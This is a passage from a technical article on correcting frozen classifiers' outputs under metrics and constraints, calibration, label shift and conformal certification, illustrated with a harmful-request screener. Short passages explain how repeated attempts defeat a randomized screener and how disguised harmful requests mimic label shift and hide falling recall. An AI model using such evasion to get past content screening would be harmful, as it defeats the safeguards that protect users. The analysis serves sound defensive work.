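The theorem does not show how to find the rules. The algorithms of Narasimhan and colleagues search for them by repeatedly calling a subroutine known as an oracle. The oracle takes a loss matrix and returns the best rule for it and an estimate of that rule's confusion matrix. With a frozen model, the oracle can apply the plug-in rule to stored probabilities, so calling it requires no training.

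On the screener, a simplified version of one of these algorithms, gradient descent-ascent, adjusts only the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose the weight starts at 3.5, and after each round the operator raises it by ten times the shortfall in recall or lowers it by ten times the excess. In the first round, the threshold is 1/4.5, or 0.22, and the rule flags bins A and B. Recall is 0.70, which is 0.10 too low, so the weight rises to 4.5. The threshold then drops to 0.18, and the rule also flags bin C. Recall is now 0.90, which is 0.10 more than necessary, so the weight returns to 3.5. The weight alternates between these two values forever, and no single round produces the best rule. But picking a round at random and using its rule flags bin C half the time, which is the best rule.

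The full algorithm also handles metrics and constraints that are curved functions of the confusion matrix. The oracle can minimize only weighted sums of errors, so the algorithm keeps a second matrix ξ, a working copy that carries the curved part of the problem. Let ψ be the loss to minimize, and let each constraint have the form φ_k ≤ 0. The algorithm looks for a balance point of

ψ(ξ) + Σ λ_ij·(C_ij − ξ_ij) + Σ μ_k·φ_k(ξ)

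where the λ_ij are prices for disagreement between the copy and the real rule's matrix, and the μ_k are prices for breaking the constraints. Each round has four steps, and a fifth follows the last round.

1. Call the oracle with λ as the loss matrix. It returns a rule h_t and its confusion matrix C_t.
2. Move ξ a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, then to the nearest valid matrix.
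3. Move λ a small step in the direction of C_t − ξ, which makes any remaining disagreement more expensive.
4. Add a small multiple of φ_k(ξ) to each μ_k. The price of a broken constraint rises, and the price of one with room to spare falls, but never below zero.
5. After T rounds, return a rule that picks one of the h_t at random, each with probability 1/T.

In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues ran this for 10,000 rounds and then pruned the result. They used a linear program to choose new weights for the rules so that the constraints held exactly on the training sample, where such weights existed. With K constraints, such a program has a solution in which at most K + 1 weights are above zero, so a single recall floor needs at most two of the thousands of rules.

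Frank–Wolfe and bisection, which solve problems without constraints, also have constrained versions. *Consistent Plug-in Classifiers for Complex Objectives and Constraints* (Tavker, Ramaswamy and Narasimhan, 2020) gives the one for Frank–Wolfe, which searches the overlap between the set of achievable confusion matrices and the set of those that satisfy the constraints. It keeps one matrix in each set and penalizes the distance between them so that they converge. The ellipsoid method is another option. It encloses the best Lagrange multipliers in a region and cuts away part of that region each round.

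The methods differ in how many oracle calls they need to come within ε of the best value. The table leaves out constant factors and treats every metric as a loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Suitable losses | Calls without constraints | Calls with K constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | convex and smooth | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Gradient descent-ascent | convex | 1/ε² | K/ε² |
| Ellipsoid | convex | d² log(d/ε) | (d + K)² log((d + K)/ε) |
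| Bisection | ratio of linear functions | log(1/ε) | K log(1/ε)/ε² |

For ε = 0.01 and no constraints, these formulas give 100 calls for Frank–Wolfe, 10,000 for gradient descent-ascent and about 5 for bisection. The number of calls for the ellipsoid method depends heavily on d. With 12 classes, it needs about 1,000 calls if the metric uses only the 12 diagonal entries, but about 200,000 if it uses all 144. Adding constraints increases the number of calls most for bisection, because each step then requires a full run of gradient descent-ascent.

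Narasimhan and colleagues recommend the ellipsoid method for problems with few classes, Frank–Wolfe for smooth metrics without constraints, and gradient descent-ascent for everything else. In two constrained tasks, the fastest method to reach a rule that met the constraint was gradient descent-ascent with 12 classes and the ellipsoid method with five.

### Why the constraint needs some slack

All of the constrained guarantees assume strict feasibility, meaning that some rule satisfies every constraint with a positive margin r (φ_k ≤ −r for every k). Flagging everything gives a recall of 1.00, so the margin is 0.20 for a recall floor of 0.80, 0.02 for a floor of 0.98, and zero for a floor of 1.00.

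The margin r limits how large the Lagrange multipliers can be. At the optimal multipliers, the best constrained rule has a penalized loss no higher than that of any other rule, including one that exceeds every floor by at least r. That slack lowers the second rule's penalized loss by at least r times the sum of the multipliers. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this reduction cannot exceed 1, so the multipliers sum to at most 1/r. Without a margin, this argument gives no upper limit, and the algorithm has no bounded range to search.

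As r shrinks, the guarantees weaken. For gradient descent-ascent, the bound on how far the rule's loss exceeds the optimum grows roughly as 1 + 1/r, which is 6 for a floor of 0.80 and 51 for a floor of 0.98. More rounds can offset part of this, but the error from stopping after T rounds falls only as 1/√T, so the screener would need about 75 times as many rounds at the higher floor to keep that part of the bound the same. The rest of the bound comes from errors in the model's probabilities and in the estimated confusion matrices, which more rounds do not reduce. The bound on how far the rule breaks the constraint stays roughly level, so the main risk of a tight floor is more false alarms than necessary.

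These are worst-case bounds, and the actual price can be far lower. If we measure false alarms as a share of harmless requests and misses as a share of harmful ones, the price at a recall floor of 0.98 is about 6.3, while the bound is 50.

### What happened in the experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial data for which they could compute the best rule. The data had three classes, with shares of 85%, 10% and 5%. The loss was the Q-mean, the root mean square of the three classes' miss rates, and each class's share of the predictions had to be within 0.01 of its true share. As the training sample grew, the split Frank–Wolfe method, gradient descent-ascent and the ellipsoid method all converged to the best loss and zero constraint violation, measured on a million test examples. The best rule was a mixture of two deterministic rules, as the theory predicts.

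On real data, the main comparison was with TFCO, a Google library that trains a new classifier with the metric and constraints built in. In an unconstrained test on CovType, a seven-class dataset, predicting the most probable class gave an H-mean loss of 1.0, the worst possible, because it got every example of at least one rare class wrong. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency lowered the loss to 0.507, and TFCO lowered it to 0.469. The plug-in methods reached 0.461 to 0.463. For a version of F1 on the same data, the loss was 0.403 with bisection and 0.486 with TFCO.

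In the constrained tests on multiclass data, the share of predictions for each class had to be within 0.01 of its true share. All three plug-in methods met this requirement on the training data but occasionally missed it on the test data. On five datasets common in fairness research, such as COMPAS, which concerns reoffending, the true positive rates of protected groups had to be within 0.05 of the overall rate. The plug-in methods' violations on these datasets were similar to TFCO's or smaller, and TFCO failed to meet the constraint on a dataset about crime in US communities because it had overfitted. The plug-in methods fit fewer parameters because the underlying probability model does not change.

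The clearest figures come from an image task with 55 classes, five of them ten times as common as the rest. Narasimhan and colleagues took probabilities from a neural network, ResNet-50, and corrected them with Frank–Wolfe and with the split version for constraints. The last column shows how far the worst class exceeded the tolerance of 0.01 on test data.

| Goal of the rule | Error rate | H-mean loss | Excess over tolerance |
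|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 0.437 | 0.709 | 0.045 |
| Low H-mean loss, no constraint | 0.481 | 0.564 | 0.029 |
| Low error, with constraint | 0.436 | 0.636 | 0.007 |
| Low H-mean loss, with constraint | 0.448 | 0.595 | 0.000 |

The constraint on class shares did not raise the error rate, but it added 0.031 to the best H-mean loss. The third rule stayed within the tolerance on the training data but exceeded it by 0.007 on new images. An operator who needs the limit to hold after deployment should therefore aim for a stricter one.

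A constraint can also add information that the model lacks. In another test, images from one of ten classes received random labels during training, but the operator knew the true share of each class. Predicting the most probable class gave an error rate of 33.2% on clean test images. Forcing the predictions to match the known shares reduced the error rate to 19.6%. A method that estimates the label noise and retrains the network reduced it to 17.9%.

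### Is a lottery acceptable?

If a random half of bin C is flagged, two people can send requests with the same score, or even the same words, and get different answers. In a hospital, the same rule would send one patient's scan to a second reader but not another's, although the model gave both the same score. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that a randomized classifier can be undesirable for ethical and engineering reasons. For example, an auditor needs a record of the random draw to reproduce a decision.

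A random rule also gives people a reason to try again. A request in bin C passes with probability 1/2 on the first attempt and 7/8 at least once in three attempts. If everyone who sends a harmful request tries up to three times, the screener stops only 5 of the 40 harmful requests in bin C, and recall falls to 0.725.

One response is to fix the draw for each request. The operator can compute a hash of the text, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, and flag the requests in bin C whose hash is even. Identical requests are then treated the same, so repeating one no longer helps. Averages stay close to those of the coin toss as long as no single text makes up much of the bin and the hash is unrelated to harm. But the corrector now needs the text as well as the score, and someone who changes a single word gets a new draw. Two requests with trivial differences can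 still receive opposite answers, so this helps auditors more than people who object to arbitrary treatment.

Another approach replaces the random rule with its most likely decision for each score, but this can break the constraint. For a recall floor of 0.75, the best rule flags a quarter of bin C, so the most likely decision for that bin is to pass. Passing the whole bin lowers recall to 0.70. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest approximating the random rule by a deterministic one with a method by Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, but they leave open how much performance and constraint satisfaction such approximations lose in general.

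The screener's safest deterministic choice is to flag all of bin C. This adds 80 false alarms and catches 20 more harmful requests than the floor requires. The excess recall is at most the share of all harmful requests that fall in the bin at the threshold. If no score covers more than 1% of harmful requests, a plain cut-off overshoots the floor by less than one percentage point, so a lottery has little benefit.

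Finer scores can therefore reduce the conflict, if the added detail carries real information about harm. Suppose bin C consists of 100 requests with a 0.3 probability of harm and 100 with a 0.1 probability. Flagging A, B and the riskier half of C catches 170 harmful requests with 130 false alarms. This catches more harmful requests than the lottery, with fewer false alarms, and involves no chance. A vendor that rounds its scores could make this possible by returning more decimals. If the model itself cannot distinguish the two halves, the operator needs another source of information, such as a second model that reads the request. Extra digits unrelated to harm would not help, because selecting requests by those digits would still be a lottery.

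## What if the frozen model's probabilities are wrong or the population changes?

So far, the screener's scores have matched the observed frequencies, and the requests have always come from the same population. Suppose the screener gives bin B a score of 0.3, although half of its requests are harmful. With the threshold at 0.35, the operator now flags only bin A, and F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Computing the threshold from the reported scores does not help, because if those scores were correct, the highest achievable F1 would be 0.64, which puts the threshold at 0.32, still above bin B's score.

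The consistency theorems for plug-in rules exclude a lasting error of this kind, but they assume that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the estimates converge when training minimizes a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, over a large enough family of models. A frozen model no longer trains, so the errors in its probabilities stay the same however many labeled examples the operator collects.

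### How the error reaches the corrected rule

For a fixed loss matrix L, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that

loss of the plug-in rule ≤ lowest possible loss + L_max · E‖η̂(X) − η(X)‖₁

Here L_max is the largest penalty in the matrix, η̂(X) lists the model's class probabilities for an input X, and η(X) lists the true ones. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over the classes, and E denotes the average over the population.

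The rule picks the class with the lowest estimated expected loss. If another class has a lower true expected loss, errors in the probabilities must have reversed the comparison. Each unit of probability error can shift the comparison by at most L_max.

In the example, the report for bin B is off by 0.2 for "harmful" and 0.2 for "harmless", a total of 0.4. Bin B holds one eighth of the requests, so the average error is 0.05. The penalties that correspond to F1 are 1.3 for a miss and 0.7 for a false alarm, so the bound on the extra loss is 1.3 × 0.05 = 0.065. The actual extra loss is 0.0375. For the rule that flags only A, π + v is 0.375, and dividing the actual extra loss by this gives 0.10, which equals the drop in F1.

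With curved metrics and constraints, the rule found by gradient descent-ascent has a similar guarantee. Its excess loss and its violation of each constraint are both at most a constant times

E‖η̂(X) − η(X)‖₁ + √d · √((d·log n·log N + log(d/δ)) / N)

where n is the number of classes, d the number of entries in the confusion matrix, N the number of labeled examples and δ the chance that the bound fails. The second term comes from estimating confusion matrices on a sample, and it shrinks as N grows. The first term is the frozen model's fixed gap.

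Bad probabilities can break a constraint even though the algorithm checks it against labels. The algorithm adjusts its penalty weights on the assumption that the oracle returns the best rule for each set of weights, and bad probabilities can make that assumption false. The estimate of any given rule's confusion matrix does not depend on the model's probabilities, so an operator can still measure on labeled data whether the final rule meets a recall floor.

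Some constraints do not involve the true labels at all. Demographic parity, for example, requires a system to give each prediction at nearly the same rate in every group. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, correct a frozen score to meet this requirement within a tolerance α. If the operator knows how the scores are distributed in each group, the corrected rule meets the tolerance whatever the quality of the scores. Errors in the scores affect only accuracy:

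0 ≤ err(h̄) − err*_α ≤ E‖f(X, A) − f*(X, A)‖₁

The left side compares the error rate of the corrected rule h̄ with the lowest error rate of any rule within the tolerance. On the right, f is the frozen score and f* is the true class probabilities, given the input X and the group A. L_max does not appear because every mistake has a loss of 1.

### Which distortions labels can repair

An operator with labeled examples can replace each reported score with the share of requests with that score that were harmful. In the example, this turns bin B's 0.3 back into 0.5, and F1 returns to 0.70. The repair works for any one-to-one distortion, meaning one that keeps different scores different.

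Common recalibration methods are less flexible than counting harmful requests bin by bin. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number, Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, and isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. With two classes, temperature scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the model's ranking, and neither does Platt scaling with a positive slope. If the screener swapped the scores of bins B and C, isotonic regression would average the two bins and assign 0.3 to both. The best F1 would then be 0.60, while counting would restore 0.70. Counting works here because there are only four scores. With thousands of distinct scores, few labeled examples share any one score, so the operator has to assume that the distortion follows some regular pattern.

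Now suppose the screener itself reports 0.3 for both B and C. Together they hold 300 requests, 90 of them harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But the best F1 is again only 0.60, and no relabeling can raise it because the corrector receives the same score for both bins.

A calibrated score nevertheless supports the best rule that uses only that score. If we treat the score as the input, the true probability of harm is the observed frequency of harm at that score, which a calibrated score equals. The plug-in rule therefore uses true probabilities and is optimal for this new problem. Xian and colleagues use this argument to split their bound. When they replace f* with the recalibrated score, the right side measures only miscalibration, which can be corrected with labeled data. The remaining distance to f* reflects information the score has lost.

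### Calibration within groups

A score can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose the half of bin C with a harm probability of 0.1 consists of 100 requests in English, and the half with a probability of 0.3 consists of 100 requests in other languages. A corrector with access to the language can then tell the halves apart, but if it flags the riskier half first, more of the false alarms will be harmless requests in other languages.

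For rules that may treat groups differently, Xian and colleagues require calibration within each group. Among the inputs in group a with score vector s, a fraction s_i must belong to class i. If the groups do not overlap, the operator can simply recalibrate each one separately. Overlapping groups are difficult because the scores must be calibrated for all of them at once, for example when the same person is a woman, a senior and a resident of some region.

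Multicalibration is calibration on every group in a collection, where the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it and showed that it is achievable for any collection of large subsets, by a predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the subsets. The algorithm finds a group and a score level at which predictions differ from observed frequencies by more than a tolerance, shifts those predictions to match, and repeats until no such gap remains. Each exact shift lowers the mean squared error by the affected share of the population times the square of the gap, so the process must end. For instance, correcting the English half of bin C lowers the error by 1/8 × 0.1², or 0.00125. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the procedure can start from any predictor, so it can be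 applied to a frozen one.

Overlap also complicates the decision rule, but according to *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), the best correction for a variety of fairness constraints is still a threshold that depends on only one parameter per group. Ten overlapping groups therefore need only ten parameters, even though they can divide a population into 1,024 combinations.

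How much multicalibration helps in practice depends on the model. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. The table gives four of their results, for the original patching algorithm, a later one that treats the task as a two-player game, and isotonic regression, which ignores groups.

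| Model and data | Uncorrected | Patching | Game-based | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, small neural networks showed no statistically significant improvement because they were already nearly multicalibrated. Naive Bayes improved greatly, but isotonic regression, which has no settings to tune, achieved most of the same improvement. On images and text, the patching algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, sometimes by half or more. It did not always beat isotonic regression, and on the product reviews it lowered accuracy from 0.867 to 0.848.

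Hansen and colleagues also found that holding data back for multicalibration could reduce accuracy, by about two percentage points in one mortgage dataset, because the model had less data to learn from. Correcting a frozen model avoids this loss, since the operator's labels could not have been used to train it anyway. The patching algorithm's guarantee still requires many labels, and the number grows as 1/(α⁴λ^1.5), where α is the tolerated error and λ is the width of the score levels. With both at 0.1, that is about 316,000 labels before constant factors.

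Later work fits the same pattern. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), post-processing was especially useful for models trained on weak labels, which started with larger violations. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the practical difficulty to the way the algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a finite set of values. An operator can reasonably start by measuring the error in each group, then try isotonic regression, and use multicalibration only if some large group still has a large error.

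### How well calibrated are current models?

Calibration varies greatly from task to task, even for one model. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested open models based on Qwen3.5 and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the caller defines and that its vendor describes as calibrated. None of these models had trained on the tasks' own labels. Calibration error was at most 0.020 for every model when sorting requests to an assistant by intent, but between 0.214 and 0.340 when classifying hate speech and offensive language, the task closest to the screener's. Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the examples in that task, and only 67.4% of those answers were correct.

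Jev's probabilities also changed between identical calls. In four runs over the same 500 examples per dataset, the predicted label stayed the same for at least 96.4% of examples, but the full list of probabilities stayed the same for as few as 19.4%. Some probabilities differed by as much as 0.29. A model with fixed weights can therefore still return different scores for the same input, and a request near the threshold may be flagged on one call and pass on the next.

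An operator also can't assume that a better model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 frontier language models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Poor probabilities can still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and state its chance for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Recalibration can build on a ranking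 like this, whereas training a model to state better confidence requires access to its weights. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such training successfully on 16 benchmarks.

### When harmful requests become rarer

Calibration holds for a particular population. Suppose the screener's original scores are correct when the operator installs it, and then the share of harmful requests falls from 25% to 5%, while the distribution of inputs within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. Statisticians call this label shift. The table shows 12,000 requests from the new population, a number that keeps all the counts whole.

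| Bin | Old score | Requests | Harmful | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 460 | 270 | 0.587 |
| B | 0.5 | 1,100 | 150 | 0.136 |
| C | 0.2 | 3,160 | 120 | 0.038 |
| D | 0.05 | 7,280 | 60 | 0.008 |

Bayes' rule gives the corrected scores without any new labels, provided that the operator knows the new share. Let p stand for the old population and q for the new one. The probability of class i given a score s is proportional to how often class i produces that score, times the share of class i. Only the share has changed, so the operator can divide out the old share and multiply by the new one:

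q(i | s) = p(i | s)·q(i)/p(i) ÷ Σ_j p(j | s)·q(j)/p(j)

For bin A, the weight of "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.18 and the weight of "harmless" is 0.1 × 0.95/0.75 = 0.127. The corrected score is 0.18/0.307, or 0.587.

With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor everywhere, here 3/19, so the ranking of the bins stays the same but the best threshold changes. Flagging A and B now gives an F1 of 0.39, while flagging A alone gives 0.51. The new threshold is half of 0.51, or about 0.25, which lies between the corrected scores of A and B. On the screener's old scale, the threshold has to rise from 0.35 to about 0.68.

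An operator who keeps flagging A and B will see some measures hold and others collapse.

| Measure | 25% harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| True negative rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Share flagged | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove the general result behind the first two rows, which is that under label shift any fixed rule gives each prediction to each true class at the same rate as before. Recall floors and caps on the false alarm rate therefore still hold, and metrics computed from these rates, such as the G-mean, do not change. Equalized odds also still holds if each class's inputs keep the same distribution within each group. Precision floors, limits on the number of flags and demographic parity are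 no longer guaranteed, because they depend on how common each class is. Accuracy rose in the example only because harmless requests, which the screener mostly handles correctly, became more common.

The best rule for a recall floor also stays the same, because the trade-off between recall and the false alarm rate has not changed. But catching one more harmful request in bin C now means about 25 more false alarms, up from 4, so the operator may no longer want the same floor.

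Covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common but the probability of harm for each input stays the same, has nearly the opposite effect. If bin D in the original population doubled to 800 requests, 40 of them harmful, the scores would still be correct and the precision of flagging A and B would still be 0.70. But recall would fall to 140/220, or 0.64. An operator therefore has to know what kind of change has occurred before relying on an old guarantee.

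### Estimating the new share without labels

Under label shift, the operator can work out the new share of harmful requests from the number of flags. The rule that flags A and B catches 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so if the new share is π′,

share flagged = 0.70·π′ + 0.10·(1 − π′)

The operator sees 13% of requests flagged, which gives π′ = 0.03/0.60 = 0.05. With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class, and the operator solves them by inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola prove that the estimate converges to the true value even if the model is biased or uncalibrated, because it uses the model's measured error rates rather than its probabilities.

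Dividing by 0.60, the gap between the two flagging rates, magnifies any error in the share flagged. Sampling noise alone gives the 5% estimate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 new requests and about 0.6 with 10,000. If the rule flagged both classes at nearly the same rate, the estimate would be useless, and if the rates were equal, the equation would have no unique solution. The method also requires every class in the new population to have appeared in the old one.

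Expectation maximization (EM) estimates the new share from the scores themselves. It starts from the old share, corrects every score by Bayes' rule, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats. On the shifted screener, the estimate goes from 25% to 16.3%, 11.8% and 9.3%, and eventually settles at 5%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

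EM needs calibrated scores. Suppose the screener reports 0.3 for bin B. Its average score in the original population is then 22.5%, but the true share is 25%, so running EM from the true share would detect a shift when there was none. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate first and start EM from the average recalibrated score. In their experiments on images, including scans for diabetic eye disease, EM after a suitable recalibration outperformed methods based on the confusion matrix. Temperature scaling alone was usually not enough, because it left the average prediction for some classes too high or too low.

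With current models, labeled data still improves calibration far more than EM does. Iqbal and colleagues simulated 50 changes in class shares and ran EM on Jev's uncalibrated probabilities, using its average prediction as the old share. EM reduced calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, where the error had been 27.9 points even without a shift. Recalibration on labeled data reduced it much more. EM also cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, because it only multiplies each probability by a factor. Jev gave the correct answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of examples, depending on the dataset.

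The most serious failure occurs when the label shift assumption is false. Suppose 25% of requests are still harmful, but attackers now disguise four fifths of them so well that they receive the same scores as harmless ones. The scores then have the same distribution as in a population where 5% of requests are harmful and none are disguised. The operator sees 13% of requests flagged, concludes that harmful requests have become rare, and believes that recall is still 0.70 when it has dropped to 0.22.

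A few labels can distinguish these two situations, but no test on the scores can. Among 100 randomly chosen requests that the screener passed, about 2 would be harmful if the share of harmful requests had really fallen, and about 22 if attackers had disguised them.

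## How many labeled examples does a guarantee need?

A few labels can reveal a large change in the traffic, but a guarantee requires a more careful count of how many are needed. The usual way to set a threshold is to label a sample and pick the highest cut-off that meets the limit on it. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 10% of harmful requests and has 200 harmful examples, with scores fine-grained enough that a cut-off can be set to miss any number of them. The highest cut-off that meets the limit then misses 20 of the 200. For about 56% of possible samples, that cut-off's true miss rate is above 10%, because the operator chose it for just meeting the limit on these particular examples, which it did partly by luck.

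Harmless requests do not count toward the 200, because the screener can miss only harmful ones. If a quarter of all requests are harmful, finding 200 means labeling about 800.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control corrects for luck by adding one imaginary failure to the sample. Each example has a loss between 0 and 1 at each cut-off. Here the loss is 1 if a harmful request passes and 0 if the screener flags it. The loss must be monotone, which means that lowering the cut-off never increases it. If R̂ is the average loss on n calibration examples, the method picks the highest cut-off for which

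n/(n + 1) · R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The examples and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem that, under this assumption, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

With 200 harmful examples and a limit of 10%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/201 ≤ 0.10, which allows at most 19 misses. The correction therefore allows one fewer miss than tuning. With fewer than nine examples, 1/(n + 1) is above 0.10, so even a sample without misses fails the condition and the operator has to flag everything.

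Angelopoulos (2026) restates the proof simply in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Someone who knew the labels of all n + 1 cases, including the new one, could pick the highest cut-off with an average loss of at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under that cut-off is at most α. The operator does not know the new case's loss, so the formula sets it to 1, the worst value. Any cut-off that keeps the average at or below α with this value also does so with the true loss, so the operator's cut-off is never higher than the one chosen with all the labels. Because the loss is monotone, the operator's loss on the new case is never larger either.

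A bad score leads to a low cut-off and many false alarms, but the proof holds for any score fixed before calibration, as Pham and colleagues point out for their corrector. The operator must therefore keep the calibration examples separate from any data used to train the scorer or choose its prompt.

### Certifying the threshold in use

This bound holds only on average over calibration samples. With 19 misses allowed, the true miss rate averages 9.95%, but it exceeds 10% for about 47% of calibration samples. A high-probability bound keeps that share small.

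*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies a hypothesis test to each candidate cut-off. The operator assumes that the cut-off breaks the limit, then computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly 10%. For 200 examples, the probability of 12 or fewer misses is 3.2%, and of 13 or fewer, 5.7%. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of failure can therefore certify a cut-off with 12 misses, but not one with 13.

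Testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the candidates, so with 100 cut-offs each p-value must be at most 0.05%. Fixed-sequence testing works without this division. The operator chooses an order in advance, such as from the lowest cut-off to the highest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad cut-off only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

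| How the operator picks the cut-off | Misses allowed in 200 | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the sample | 20 | 56% |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | 47% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 12 | at most 3.2% |
| Bonferroni, 100 cut-offs | 7 | under 0.05% |

With at least 95% probability, all the cut-offs that the procedure certifies meet the limit. The operator can therefore choose any of them, such as the one with the fewest false alarms on the same data.

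A procedure can guarantee several limits at once by giving each setting the largest of its p-values, one for each limit. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set two thresholds for an image classifier. The classifier could reject at most 5% of ordinary images as outside its task, and its answer could omit the correct class for at most 1% of the rest. They used 8,000 calibration images and accepted a 10% chance of failure. One of their procedures broke a limit in 10% of random splits, the permitted share. The classifier still rejected more than 99% of images from another dataset.

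Learn then Test also works for non-monotone measures such as precision, which can rise and fall as the cut-off moves. For such measures, the last step of the proof for conformal risk control fails, and Angelopoulos notes that the original method can miss its target arbitrarily badly. *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, a worked example in the documentation of the MAPIE software library, controls precision by learning a good order of cut-offs on separate data and then testing them in that order.

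Angelopoulos recovers an average guarantee for cut-offs that are stable. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking of scores by which the cut-off moves when one example is removed. The error rate among the cases that the system accepts is then at most

α + 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1)

With α = 0.10, 1,000 examples and an average K of 5, this comes to 10.9%. The operator has to estimate the average K by resampling, so the result is not a strict guarantee.

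### Rare failures

The smallest sample that can certify a limit is one without any misses. If the true miss rate is p, the screener catches all n examples with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

| Miss rate to certify | Examples needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
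| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

If n examples contain no misses, they certify a miss rate of at most about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to reach the figure of three billion for software. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies the bounds behind this approximation to AI agents and traces them to work published in 1934.

Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 examples if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses both sample sizes to certify how reliably a frozen model tracks events in long inputs. Each input contains about 43,700 events and passes only if the model reads every one correctly. The whole input counts as one example because errors within it may depend on each other. Words from the same conversation can't be counted as separate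 examples for the same reason. A sample of 299 inputs contains about 13 million events but certifies only that at least 99% of inputs pass.

Publicly available safety tests are too small to detect rare failures reliably. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts. Passing all of them shows only that the rate of harmful responses is below 0.14%, or about one in 701.

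Severe behavior is often rare, so examples are hard to find. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, certifying a miss rate of 1% takes 299 such requests, and finding them in ordinary traffic means reviewing about 3 million. Experts can write the examples instead, but the bound then covers only requests like theirs, and real attackers may write different ones. Even a certified failure rate of one in a million would allow ten failures a day in a service that handles 10 million requests daily.

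Two methods need fewer trials, but both require additional knowledge. One, in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, uses symbolic reasoning to prove a program correct on all but a small region of its inputs, then samples from that region. If an input falls in that region with probability one in a million, then 2,995 runs without a failure there certify an overall failure rate of at most one in a billion. This method works only for properties that a computer can prove, which excludes harmlessness.

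The other way is to break a rare failure into stages. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a probability of at most 1% given the steps before it, the probability of the disaster is at most one in a million. Establishing the 1% limits with a 5% total chance of error, divided evenly among the stages, takes 408 clean trials per stage. But the trials for the later stages must start from situations that represent how real runs reach those stages, and the operator may never have seen a real run do so.

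### Thresholds calibrated for language models

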